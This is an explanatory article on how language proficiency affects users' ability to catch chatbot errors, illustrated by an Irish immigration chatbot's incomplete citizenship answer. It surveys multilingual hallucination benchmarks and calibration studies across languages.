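# Language proficiency and users' ability to catch chatbot errors

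## How a user catches a chatbot's error, and where language comes in

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in dozens of languages and make errors in all of them. An error does the most harm when the reader believes it. Whether readers notice an error depends on what they know about the subject, whether they pick up on cues in the wording and whether they check other sources. Each of these may depend on how well they know the language of the answer.

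Researchers call the language a person grew up with a first language (L1) and any language learned later a second language (L2). Proficiency is how well a person knows a language, and European examiners grade it from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). Many people live and deal with officials in a language they know only partly. Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Beyond Language* that more than 25 million people aged five and over in the United States report speaking English less than "very well".

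### A wrong answer about Irish citizenship

Ireland's Department of Justice runs a chatbot called Tara for questions about immigration and citizenship. It gave scripted answers until the department rebuilt it on Microsoft's Copilot AI. In a trial of the new version, Tara said any "adult who has legally lived in Ireland" for five years can apply for citizenship. The sentence is clear and grammatical but false, as the Dublin Inquirer reported in *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?* Officials had marked almost all of the trial answers as correct.

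Only "reckonable" residence counts towards Irish citizenship. According to Immigration Service Delivery's official guide for applicants, *Becoming an Irish Citizen Guide*, most people need five reckonable years out of the last nine, and time on a student permission (Stamp 2 or 2A) does not count. The guide's short version of the rule requires the applicant to have lived legally in Ireland and to have "5 years (reckonable) residence". A reader who misses the word in brackets could conclude that any five years of legal residence are enough.

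The missing adjective matters most to people who came to Ireland to study, and many of them came to study English. An earlier article in the Dublin Inquirer described Nivelton Alves de Farias, a geography teacher from Brazil who arrived in 2006 as a language student. He spent nine years on student permissions, paying taxes throughout, and none of those years counted. He did not use the chatbot, but suppose someone in a similar position does today. She has lived in Dublin for six years, the first three as a student. Her English is intermediate, and she asks Tara her question in English.

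### From reading the answer to acting on it

A user has to understand a chatbot's sentence before she can doubt it. Tara's sentence is easy enough for an intermediate learner. Erin, a scripted chatbot for asylum seekers that the Department of Justice has since retired, was harder to understand. It called the asylum interview the "section 35 interview", after a clause of the law, and the Dublin Inquirer found in *For “urgent” questions, the Department of Justice directs asylum seekers to a chatbot* that even people with good English could struggle with its jargon. A user with limited proficiency may miss a false claim because she doesn't understand it. She may also misread a correct answer and come away with a false belief, which no test of the model's accuracy would count as an error.

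The user may then look for signs of doubt. Linguists use the term epistemic markers for phrases that signal how sure a speaker is, such as "I think" and "definitely". Markers of doubt are called hedges, or "weakeners" in some papers, including Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou's *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). Markers of certainty are called strengtheners or boosters. Native readers respond to such phrases. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), readers judged a model's answer markedly less likely to be right when its explanation opened with words like "I am not sure". Second-language readers may miss a hedge or weigh it differently.

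Tara's answer, as reported, contains no hedge that the user could have missed. The department instead has a separate page, Immigration Service Delivery's *Chatbot (‘Tara’) Disclaimer*, which disclaims any guarantee of "the accuracy, reliability or timeliness of the results". Reading that page requires some legal English, and because it covers every answer equally, it gives the user no reason to doubt this answer more than any other.

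Some readers also judge an answer by how it sounds. One participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders see ChatGPT, could sometimes tell that an answer was wrong because the wording "was a weird way to say it". A language learner is less likely to notice odd wording. It is unclear how much this limits her ability to catch errors, since Tara's false sentence read as smoothly as a true one would have.

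Comparing the claim with what one already knows is probably the most powerful check, and it depends least on language. Another participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* noticed errors on topics they were already researching. A Brazilian student who has heard friends complain about Stamp 2 is more likely to catch Tara's mistake than a Dubliner with perfect English who has never needed a visa. Language could still interfere if reading takes most of the student's attention and leaves less for the comparison.

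Without such knowledge, native speakers do badly too. Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 native English speakers in the United States a model's answers to hard exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then calculated the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. In a further experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old, and newer ones make different mistakes. Still, if L1 readers are close to guessing on unfamiliar topics, L2 readers have little room to do worse, and a study that finds no difference between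 the groups may only have asked questions that neither could judge.

If nothing in the answer looks wrong, the user has to decide whether to check it anyway, and she may not know which details matter. Writing in *The Throughline*, the journalist Dara Lind (2026) gives the example of a person seeking asylum in the United States who does not know that officials generally deny applications filed more than a year after arrival. That person will not mention the date, and the chatbot will not detect the omission. Limited English proficiency could make a user more or less likely to check. If she distrusts her English, she may look for a second source, or she may blame her English for a puzzling sentence when the fault is in the answer.

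To check a chatbot's answer, the user has to find a source and read it. The official guide gives the correct rule under a plain heading about time that does not count, but the guide is long, and a reader who stops at the summary has to know what "reckonable" means. The government site has a menu of thirteen other languages, including Brazilian Portuguese. Migrant Project's *Citizenship*, on an Irish advice site, explains "reckonable" in two sentences. A search can also lead the user to citizenshipcalculator.pages.dev, an unofficial page that cites the Irish Nationality and Citizenship Act but wrongly states that student years count. She would then have checked the answer and become more confident in the error. Telling an official page from an imitation depends partly on recognizing tone and register, which learners tend to master late.

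Finally, she decides whether to apply now. If she does, only three of her six years in Dublin count towards the five she needs, so the department may refuse her, and it does not refund the fee.

### Four situations that studies often mix

The imaginary applicant uses English as a second language. Her situation is one of four that differ in what the model and the reader each do well.

Native English speakers have two advantages when they use a chatbot in English. They have full command of the language, and English is the best example of a high-resource language, meaning one with a great deal of digital text from which a model can learn. Most research on trust in chatbots is about these users.

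People who use a chatbot in their own language instead of English read its answers as well as English speakers read answers in English, so weak reading doesn't explain any errors they miss. But the model may make more errors in their language, especially if it is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text.

People who use a chatbot in English as a second language are often reading in their weaker language while the model works in its strongest. This situation is common. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. In Asian and African countries, English made up a far larger share of the conversations than the number of English speakers would predict, and languages that models handled poorly were especially rare. Models have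 improved since 2024, so the pull towards English may have weakened, but it remains. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of people who speak Papiamentu/o, Dutch, English and Spanish, participants still named English most often (66.7%) as their language for talking to AI.

In the last situation, a person reads a translation but cannot read the original. Translators distinguish fluency errors, which make the text read badly, from adequacy errors, which change its meaning. A careful reader can spot a fluency error from the translation alone, but may find no sign of an adequacy error there. The person harmed may also be someone other than the reader. Context reported in *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* that an AI app translated the papers of a Brazilian asylum seeker in immigration detention in California, and the form went to the court with the wrong city and state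 and with sentences reversed. The court could read only the English, and the applicant was in a poor position to check it.

Much confusion comes from comparing people across these situations as if only one thing had changed. Between Americans using English and Japanese people using Japanese, the model's accuracy, its style of hedging and the readers' habits all differ. Comparing L1 and L2 readers of the same English text holds the model constant, but the two groups may still differ in schooling or income. Huang and colleagues interviewed 14 patient navigators, who help Spanish-speaking patients through the US health system. The navigators talked about low literacy, unstable access to technology and fear of disclosing personal information, as well as about English. Any of these may contribute to a gap between language groups in daily life.

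### Calibration, sensitivity and reliance

Factuality is the degree to which an answer's claims are true. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that lacks support in its source. Tara's answer shows that a chatbot can also make an error by leaving out a condition, without inventing anything.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence. If 90 of them are right, its confidence fits its accuracy; if only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Suppose it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are right, a gap of 5 points. The average of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each batch, is the expected calibration error:

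(100/200) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.125, or 12.5 points

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of zero. Chatbot users rarely see a model's confidence as a percentage, so the wording of its answers has to convey it. Rathi and colleagues therefore measure overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong.

Good calibration alone does not help readers pick out errors. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. To tell them apart, a reader needs sensitivity, a term from signal detection theory for how well a person distinguishes true from false, apart from any general tendency to believe or doubt. Suppose two readers each see 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Both reject 5 of the wrong answers, but the first also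 rejects 9 of the right ones, while the second rejects 45. The second reader has rejected half of each kind, which is no better than chance.

Reliance is acting on an AI answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) collects definitions of overreliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Trust is an attitude and can differ from behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes the two and treats overreliance as usually unintended. For example, the Irish asylum office closed its phone line in August 2024, and its automated emails sent people with urgent questions to the chatbot Erin. A person with no trust in chatbots might have relied on Erin because they had no one else to ask, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a test of whether people catch errors.

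### The undetected error rate

The model's accuracy and the reader's judgement combine in one quantity, the share of answers that are wrong and that the user does not recognise as wrong:

undetected error rate = error rate × share of errors missed

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Answers wrong | Errors missed | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker using English | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
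| Speaker of another language using that language | 12% | 50% | 6.0% |
| Second-language user of English | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
| Second-language user of a language in which the model is weaker | 12% | 60% | 7.2% |

The undetected error rate rises by 2.2 percentage points from the top row to the bottom row, or 22 more undetected errors in every 1,000 answers. The weaker model alone would add 1 point (12% × 50% = 6%), as would the weaker reader alone (10% × 60% = 6%). The remaining 0.2 points come from combining the two, because the weaker reader also misses a larger share of the weaker model's extra errors. Each disadvantage alone raises the rate by a fifth, and together they raise it by 44%.

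The two middle rows apply to bilingual people, many of whom choose daily between using a chatbot in their own language and using it in English. With these numbers, the model makes fewer errors in English, but the user reads English less well and misses a larger share of them, so the rate of uncaught errors is the same in both languages. If the model were wrong 20% of the time in the user's own language, the rate of uncaught errors there would be 10%, and English would be safer. If the model were equally good in both languages, the user's own language would be safer. Researchers would have to measure which case applies to a given language and level of English.

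The share of errors missed in the formula depends on the kind of errors, because garbled sentences are easier to catch than a missing "reckonable". Users could therefore in principle miss fewer errors from a model that makes more of them. The error rate depends on what people ask as well as the language they ask in. Lind describes a test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which even the best model gave incomplete answers to the vast majority of immigration questions. Models that could search the web supplied less than a third of what the experts were looking for on rules from 2025 and 2026. Immigrants have more reason than most to ask such questions, so they would encounter more errors than their neighbours even if every model worked equally well in every language.

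An undetected error harms someone only if a person acts on it. A false belief about citizenship does no harm until the person applies, when they may lose a fee and months of waiting. In medicine the harm can come within hours. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that a test of ChatGPT Health found 93% accuracy on routine cases, but that in 51.6% of emergencies the chatbot recommended slower care than the patient needed. Accuracy was only 35.2% on non-urgent cases, but there the chatbot often suggested care that the patient did not need. An average over all cases would count an unnecessary visit the same as a delay in emergency care. A doctor might still catch an error that the patient has missed, but this is harder when they don't share a first language. Patients with limited English already suffer more misdiagnoses and more complications with medication,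 Huang and colleagues note, and hospitals often don't use interpreters because of cost, time or policy. Without an interpreter, these patients have to discuss the chatbot's advice with the doctor in their second language.

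## Benchmark tests of accuracy in different languages

The undetected error rate depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Researchers estimate this by testing a model in several languages on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The published results conflict. One study of 30 languages found no link between errors and the amount of text a language has online, while another found far more errors in Icelandic than in English. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how researchers write the questions and count the errors.

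### How researchers build a multilingual test

The cheapest way to test a model in many languages is to translate an English test. Global MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that exists in 42 languages. Every language gets the same questions, so a low score in Yoruba can't be due to harder questions, though it may be due to a bad translation. If an English question asks whether years on a student permission count as "reckonable" residence in Ireland, and the translator writes "legal" instead, the right answer changes from no to yes. A model that correctly answers yes is then marked wrong against the original answer key.

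Translated tests also keep the subject matter of the originals. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that such tests measure whether a model can answer Western-centred questions in another language. A person writing in Thai may instead want to know about local mourning customs. A model could score equally well in every language on a translated exam and still make more errors on the questions people in Thailand ask. Native speakers can instead write questions from local sources. These are more relevant, but they differ between languages, and one language's set may be harder than another's.

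Accuracy scores also depend on the form of the answer. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) gives models the same claims in eight languages, including English, German, Arabic and Turkish, and the models reply TRUE or FALSE. Several models lean strongly towards one verdict in some languages. If half the claims are true and a model replies TRUE to nearly all of them in Turkish, its accuracy is about 50%, even if it gives the true claims a higher probability than the false ones. The paper therefore uses the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for readers, the chance that a true item ranks above a false one. The language gap is the English figure minus the average of the other seven. This is a sensible way to test how well a model can distinguish true claims from false ones, but plain accuracy is closer to a Turkish user's experience, because she sees only the verdict.

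Checking a long answer for errors requires a reference text, such as a Wikipedia article, and someone to compare the two. People are too slow and expensive to check thousands of answers in dozens of languages, so researchers train a detector, a second model that marks false or unsupported words. The detector may also be less accurate in languages with little training text. Flagging correct words in Icelandic answers, for example, would make the chatbot seem less accurate in Icelandic than it is, while missing errors would make it seem more accurate.

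A low score can have causes other than trouble with the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds that a large Qwen model's errors on translated competition mathematics and general-knowledge questions mostly reflect faulty reasoning or missing facts. Rising scores may therefore come from better reasoning, with little change in how well the model handles the language. A reader who believes a wrong answer is misled whatever caused the error.

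### A study of 30 languages

A language's digital footprint is the amount of text it has online. English accounts for nearly half of the world's URLs, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* One would expect models to make more errors in languages with a small footprint. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this on answers of realistic length. They selected 25,685 Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions about them, and put the questions to 11 open models from six families (Llama, Aya, EuroLLM, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), all small enough to run on a single good graphics card.

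Their detector learned from about 30,000 English training examples with planted errors, which they translated by machine into all 30 languages. It marks hallucinated tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Because it makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its counts with two figures for each language. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are really hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags:

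hallucination rate = (precision × tokens flagged) / (recall × all tokens)

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 out of 10,000 tokens as errors, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. About 600 of the flags are correct. Since these are three quarters of all the errors, there are about 800 errors in total, and the error rate is about 8%.

The models' average hallucination rates across languages ranged from 7% to 12%. Their answers in high-resource languages were longer and contained more hallucinated tokens. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia. The rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.83%), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.81%).

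The Sindhi figure is somewhat doubtful. The correction works only if the detector's precision and recall are right for Sindhi, and the researchers estimated both from answers in which GPT-4 had planted the errors. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, they also paid people to mark the errors, and the detector did much worse against the human labels. In German its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 89.5 to 65.0. The researchers respond that their formula uses only the ratio of precision to recall, and that the hallucination rates from the two kinds of label correlated strongly (0.83). But all five languages, unlike Sindhi, have plenty of text. Where several people had marked the same passage, the researchers also kept the labels of whoever agreed most with GPT-4, which makes a match more likely. And since the questions came from each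 language's own Wikipedia, the Sindhi ones may have been easier. The study is therefore weak evidence that Sindhi speakers get more accurate answers than Hebrew speakers, though it is good evidence that errors don't rise steadily as a language's online presence shrinks.

Models that officially support more languages hallucinated more (correlation 0.88, p = 0.049). EuroLLM supports 35 languages, while the Gemma models, which had the lowest rates, officially support only English. With so few model families, one unusual family could produce this correlation, and the families also differ in many other ways. More convincingly, smaller models hallucinated more than larger ones overall, and the difference grew with the number of languages supported. Perhaps a small model has too little capacity to store facts and also handle many languages. If so, the problem should be milder in the much larger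 models behind popular chatbots.

### Higher error rates in Danish and Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the pattern that ul Islam and colleagues had expected but didn't find. They gave five open models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in it, so the models only had to stay faithful to the text and didn't need to recall facts. To train a detector for each language, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers as plausible false ones. The table shows the share of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token.

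| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

All five models had the fewest flagged answers in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic. The smallest model is tiny by current standards, and few people would use it as a chatbot. The two largest had similar rates in German and Danish, but nearly a fifth of their Icelandic answers still contained a flagged token.

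Unlike ul Islam and colleagues, Thoresen and Smart report the detector's raw counts. They warn that the detector may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages, where its training data are noisier. Models also tend to split words in these languages into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a correct answer takes 25 tokens in English and 50 in Icelandic, and the detector has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each token. If these mistakes are independent, it will flag 12% of correct English answers and 22% of correct Icelandic ones.

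False alarms probably don't explain the whole pattern. In tests on planted errors, the detector was about 90% accurate in both German and Danish, but it flagged three times as many of the smallest model's answers in Danish as in German. In Icelandic, it flagged 60% of the smallest model's answers and 18% of Cogito-Qwen-32B's, so most of the 60% are likely to be real errors. Icelandic speakers would have to check the flagged answers to establish how many of the 18% are real.

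Both studies may be right. A model answering from memory needs facts that it may have learned from text in any language, but to answer from an Icelandic article it has to read Icelandic. Similarly, when someone pastes in a letter from the tax office and asks what it means, the model has to read the language the letter is written in.

### Errors per word and errors per answer

Ul Islam and colleagues found more hallucinated words in high-resource languages, but no relation between a language's resources and its rate of hallucination. These results can both hold if answers in high-resource languages are longer. For example, a 300-word answer with 6 wrong words has the same 2% error rate as a 100-word answer with 2.

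Whether to count errors per claim or per answer depends on how the reader uses the answer. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A reader who wants a single fact, such as an application fee, faces a 5% risk however long the answer is. But a reader who follows the whole answer, such as a list of steps for a citizenship application, needs every step to be right. The chance of at least one error is 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) for an answer with four claims and 46% (1 − 0.95¹²) for one with twelve.

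Comparisons between languages and models also depend on whether hallucinations are counted by token or by answer. For Qwen3-0.6B, Thoresen and Smart found that the share of hallucinated tokens was about twice as high in Danish as in German (17% and 9%), while the share of answers containing hallucinations was three times as high. The best model for Icelandic was Cogito-Llama-70B by tokens and Cogito-Qwen-32B by answers.

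Short answers leave things out, and neither count includes these omissions. In Tara's case, for example, where "reckonable" was missing, a detector would have no invented word to mark. A model that writes briefly in Sindhi could have a low hallucination rate and still omit what the reader most needs. The most useful measure for a reader would be the share of answers that would lead her to do the wrong thing, whether through a false claim or a missing one, but these benchmarks don't measure that. The closest available substitute is the share of wrong answers to questions that have one short, definite answer.

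### Frontier models in 2026

A few years ago, chatbots were much less accurate in some languages than in English. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI published results from a test in several African languages. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English and 6.1 in Amharic, while GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 and 42.7, which cut the gap from 74 points to 51. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer et al., May 2025) still described a large gap between a small group of dominant languages and the rest.

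The best models have since closed much of the gap between languages on translated exams. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the model averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. With averages this high, scores like GPT-4o mini's in Amharic can't be common. A few languages could still lag far behind, since 40 languages at 95% and two at 74% would also average 94%. Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language but gives no scores for individual languages.

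Questions from local sources appear somewhat harder. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.2% on Global MMLU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. The two tests differ in their questions and languages, so the 2.7-point difference doesn't measure how much difficulty translated questions miss. Both tests are also multiple-choice, so the model only has to pick the right answer from a list of options, which chatbot users rarely supply.

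*MSQA* comes closer to normal use. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages about local history, customs, beliefs, expressions and culture, each with a single short answer. Chen and colleagues asked 21 models each question five times, without web search. Their main score, on a scale of 0 to 100, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with its accuracy on the questions it attempts. The table gives this score for four of the models.

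| Language | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 54.8 |
| French | 79.7 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Russian | 77.1 | 65.3 | 57.5 | 38.2 |
| Korean | 73.9 | 62.4 | 45.8 | 27.7 |
| Thai | 71.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 28.3 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 59.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| Malay | 70.4 | 51.8 | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| Spanish | 68.2 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
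| Indonesian | 62.9 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 36.7 |
| Chinese | 56.8 | 44.5 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| Japanese | 52.8 | 48.0 | 34.9 | 16.4 |

The gap between English and the average of the other ten languages is about 3 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 12 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17 for Kimi-K2.6. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 score higher in French and Russian than in English. All 21 models score lower in Japanese and Malay than in English. However, the question sets differ in difficulty. The Japanese set contains more questions on obscure history and beliefs, and the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier than most.

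Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. Gemini-3.1-Pro scores 1 point lower in Korean than in English, GPT-5.5 scores nearly 4 points higher, and Kimi-K2.6 scores 27 points lower. The questions' difficulty can't explain why these gaps differ so much. A Korean speaker's risk of a wrong answer therefore depends heavily on which chatbot she uses, much more than an English speaker's does.

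The scores don't show how often models make errors in everyday use. The question writers tested questions on GPT-5 and two Chinese models, then reviewed any that a model got right in more than three of five attempts and could revise or replace them. This made the test harder, and because they did it in every language, it may also have hidden part of the gap between languages. If models do well on ordinary English questions and badly on ordinary Malay ones, removing the easy questions makes the scores in the two languages more alike. Another weakness is that the top-scoring model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, also graded the answers, although it only had to compare each one with a known solution.

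Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh by the main score but gave the fewest wrong answers, 21.7% compared with 29.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 43.2% for GPT-5.5. It did this by giving no definite answer to 38.8% of the questions, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Readers can't mistake these non-answers for facts, so if they noticed half the wrong answers from each model, GPT-5.5 would leave about 22 undetected errors per 100 questions and Opus 4.7 about 11. However, users of Opus 4.7 would also get fewer right answers than users of GPT-5.5 (39.5% compared with 55.1%).

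Non-answers may also explain why Opus 4.7 scored only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. The previous version, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 and 51.0 on the same questions, and the newer model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the low scores as gaps in cultural coverage. If Opus 4.7 mostly declined to answer, it would have been less useful to Thai speakers than to English speakers, but it would not necessarily have misled them more often.

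The largest remaining gaps are probably in languages that *MSQA* leaves out. It doesn't include Amharic, Yoruba, Swahili, Arabic or Hindi. For the smallest of these languages, the current evidence on the best models is mostly average scores on translated exams.

Asking in English may not close the gap for people who also know the language. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5. Web search in the original language raised it to 25.9, and combining the two brought no further gain. The researchers found direct evidence in English for just 43 of the 913 non-English questions. A Thai speaker who asks about local matters like these in English would gain little accuracy and would have to judge the answer in her second language.

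## Tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy in each language

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. A Thai speaker could tolerate a chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time if its wrong answers, and only those, were marked as uncertain. In tests across languages, most models' confidence matches their accuracy less closely outside English. The gap is large for small and older models, and usually a few percentage points for the newest open models.

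### Probabilities, percentages and phrases

Researchers use the word "confidence" for three things. One is a score for the whole answer, based on the probabilities a language model computes for each possible next token as it writes. In a multiple-choice test, the score is usually the probability of the chosen option. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer doesn't score low just for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.6.

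Confidence can also be a number that the model states, such as "80%" when a user asks how sure it is. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may not match the computed probability. Finally, confidence can mean the wording, such as "I think" or "definitely". Users see the wording and can ask for a number, but they rarely see the probability.

A model's confidence and accuracy can differ widely. *Confidently Wrong* (Krause, Tufa and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 1,000 trivia questions in each of six languages, with a native speaker of each language labelling the answers. The model was right 83% of the time in English, 78% in German and 13% in Hindi, but its wording was confident in 99% of the English and German answers and in all of the Hindi ones. Its computed probabilities correlated weakly to moderately with correctness in every language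 except Hindi, but its wording barely reflected this. The errors were obvious in Amharic, where 72% of the answers were unintelligible, but harder to notice in Hindi, where clear, confident answers were usually false.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers by confidence into bins, often 10 or 15. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

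Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Thai, with two bins. The numbers are invented.

| Bin | Average confidence | Right in English | Right in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 less confident answers | 60% | 22 (55%) | 14 (35%) |
| 60 more confident answers | 90% | 51 (85%) | 39 (65%) |

English: 0.4 × |60 − 55| + 0.6 × |90 − 85| = 5 points

Thai: 0.4 × |60 − 35| + 0.6 × |90 − 65| = 25 points

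In both languages, the more confident answers are right 30 percentage points more often than the less confident ones, so confidence still helps a user decide which answers to check. But a user who checks only the less confident answers would miss 9 errors in English and 21 in Thai.

The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that is 60% confident and right 85% of the time is also off by 25 points, but it leads readers to doubt good answers rather than trust bad ones.

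### MlingConf: general questions and local questions

In *MLINGCONF*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They measured confidence using computed probabilities, stated percentages and a method called P(True), in which researchers show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true and read off the probability of the word "True". They did not test the confidence conveyed by the models' wording.

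The language-neutral questions covered trivia, school mathematics, common sense and science. GPT-4 translated them from English, and the researchers dropped those whose translations didn't match. The table averages the results over the three methods and four subjects. Ranking is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Language | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, Llama 3.1 | Ranking, GPT-3.5 | Ranking, Llama 3.1 |
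|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.0 | 22.8 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| French | 29.8 | 22.6 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 29.7 | 33.6 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 30.8 | 34.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Thai | 41.1 | 34.8 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely in most other languages than in English, but it was about as useful for judging which of two answers was more likely to be correct. In Thai, for example, confidence ranked answers about as well as in English, but the percentages that GPT-3.5 stated were off by about 37 points, compared with about 19 in English.

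No single method worked best. Stated percentages were the best calibrated for GPT-3.5 in English, and computed probabilities were the best calibrated for Llama 3.1. On common-sense questions in Japanese and Thai, GPT-3.5's computed probabilities ranked answers slightly worse than chance (0.48, where 0.5 is chance). Calibration was not always better in English. On mathematics, Llama 3.1's stated percentages were off by 50 points in English and 35 in Thai.

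The researchers also had GPT-4 write language-specific questions about the history, geography, culture and celebrities of places where people speak the five languages, and kept 857 after checking the translations. The model did best when it first identified the language a question related to and then answered in that language, with 79.5% accuracy and an ECE of 10.3. Using English for every question was nearly as good, with 77.7% accuracy and an ECE of 12.2. Using Thai for every question, including those about France and Japan, gave 35.2% accuracy and an ECE of 40.7.

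Matching the language to the topic improved accuracy much more than calibration in a later test by Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write new local questions of the same kind, checked them, and put them to ten small open models in six languages. Asking and answering in the topic's own language, instead of in one other language, raised accuracy from 51% to 61% but lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 28.5 to 26.4.

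They also varied the language of the instruction that asks whether an answer is true, while keeping the answer fixed. This alone changed the average ECE by up to 4 points. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The labels "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout, which may have confused the models, but the confidence scores still depended on the language of the instruction as well as on the answer.

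### Overconfidence and underconfidence in small open models

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of open models on human-translated multiple-choice questions. On an exam in 15 languages, seven of the eight were better calibrated in English than on average in the other languages. Llama 3's expected calibration error was 4.6 in English and 23.1 in the other languages, a gap of 18.5 points. The gap was only 1.6 points for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. The eighth family, Olmo 3, was poorly calibrated in all the languages.

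Llama 3 tended to be underconfident outside English, so its confidence scores would have led users to reject good answers. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. The two models had similar average expected calibration error (ECE) outside English (23.1 and 26.8) because ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Users in those languages would need to trust Llama 3's answers more than its scores suggest, and Aya's less.

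A model can also have a low ECE when its answers are little better than guesses. After English, Llama 3 was best calibrated in Yoruba, with an ECE of 8.2, because its confidence and accuracy were both low. It got only 27% of the Yoruba questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Its confidence also barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.58). Unlike Xue and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that ranking was worse outside English in all eight families. The two studies used different questions, and human translators may have produced harder ones than GPT-4 did.

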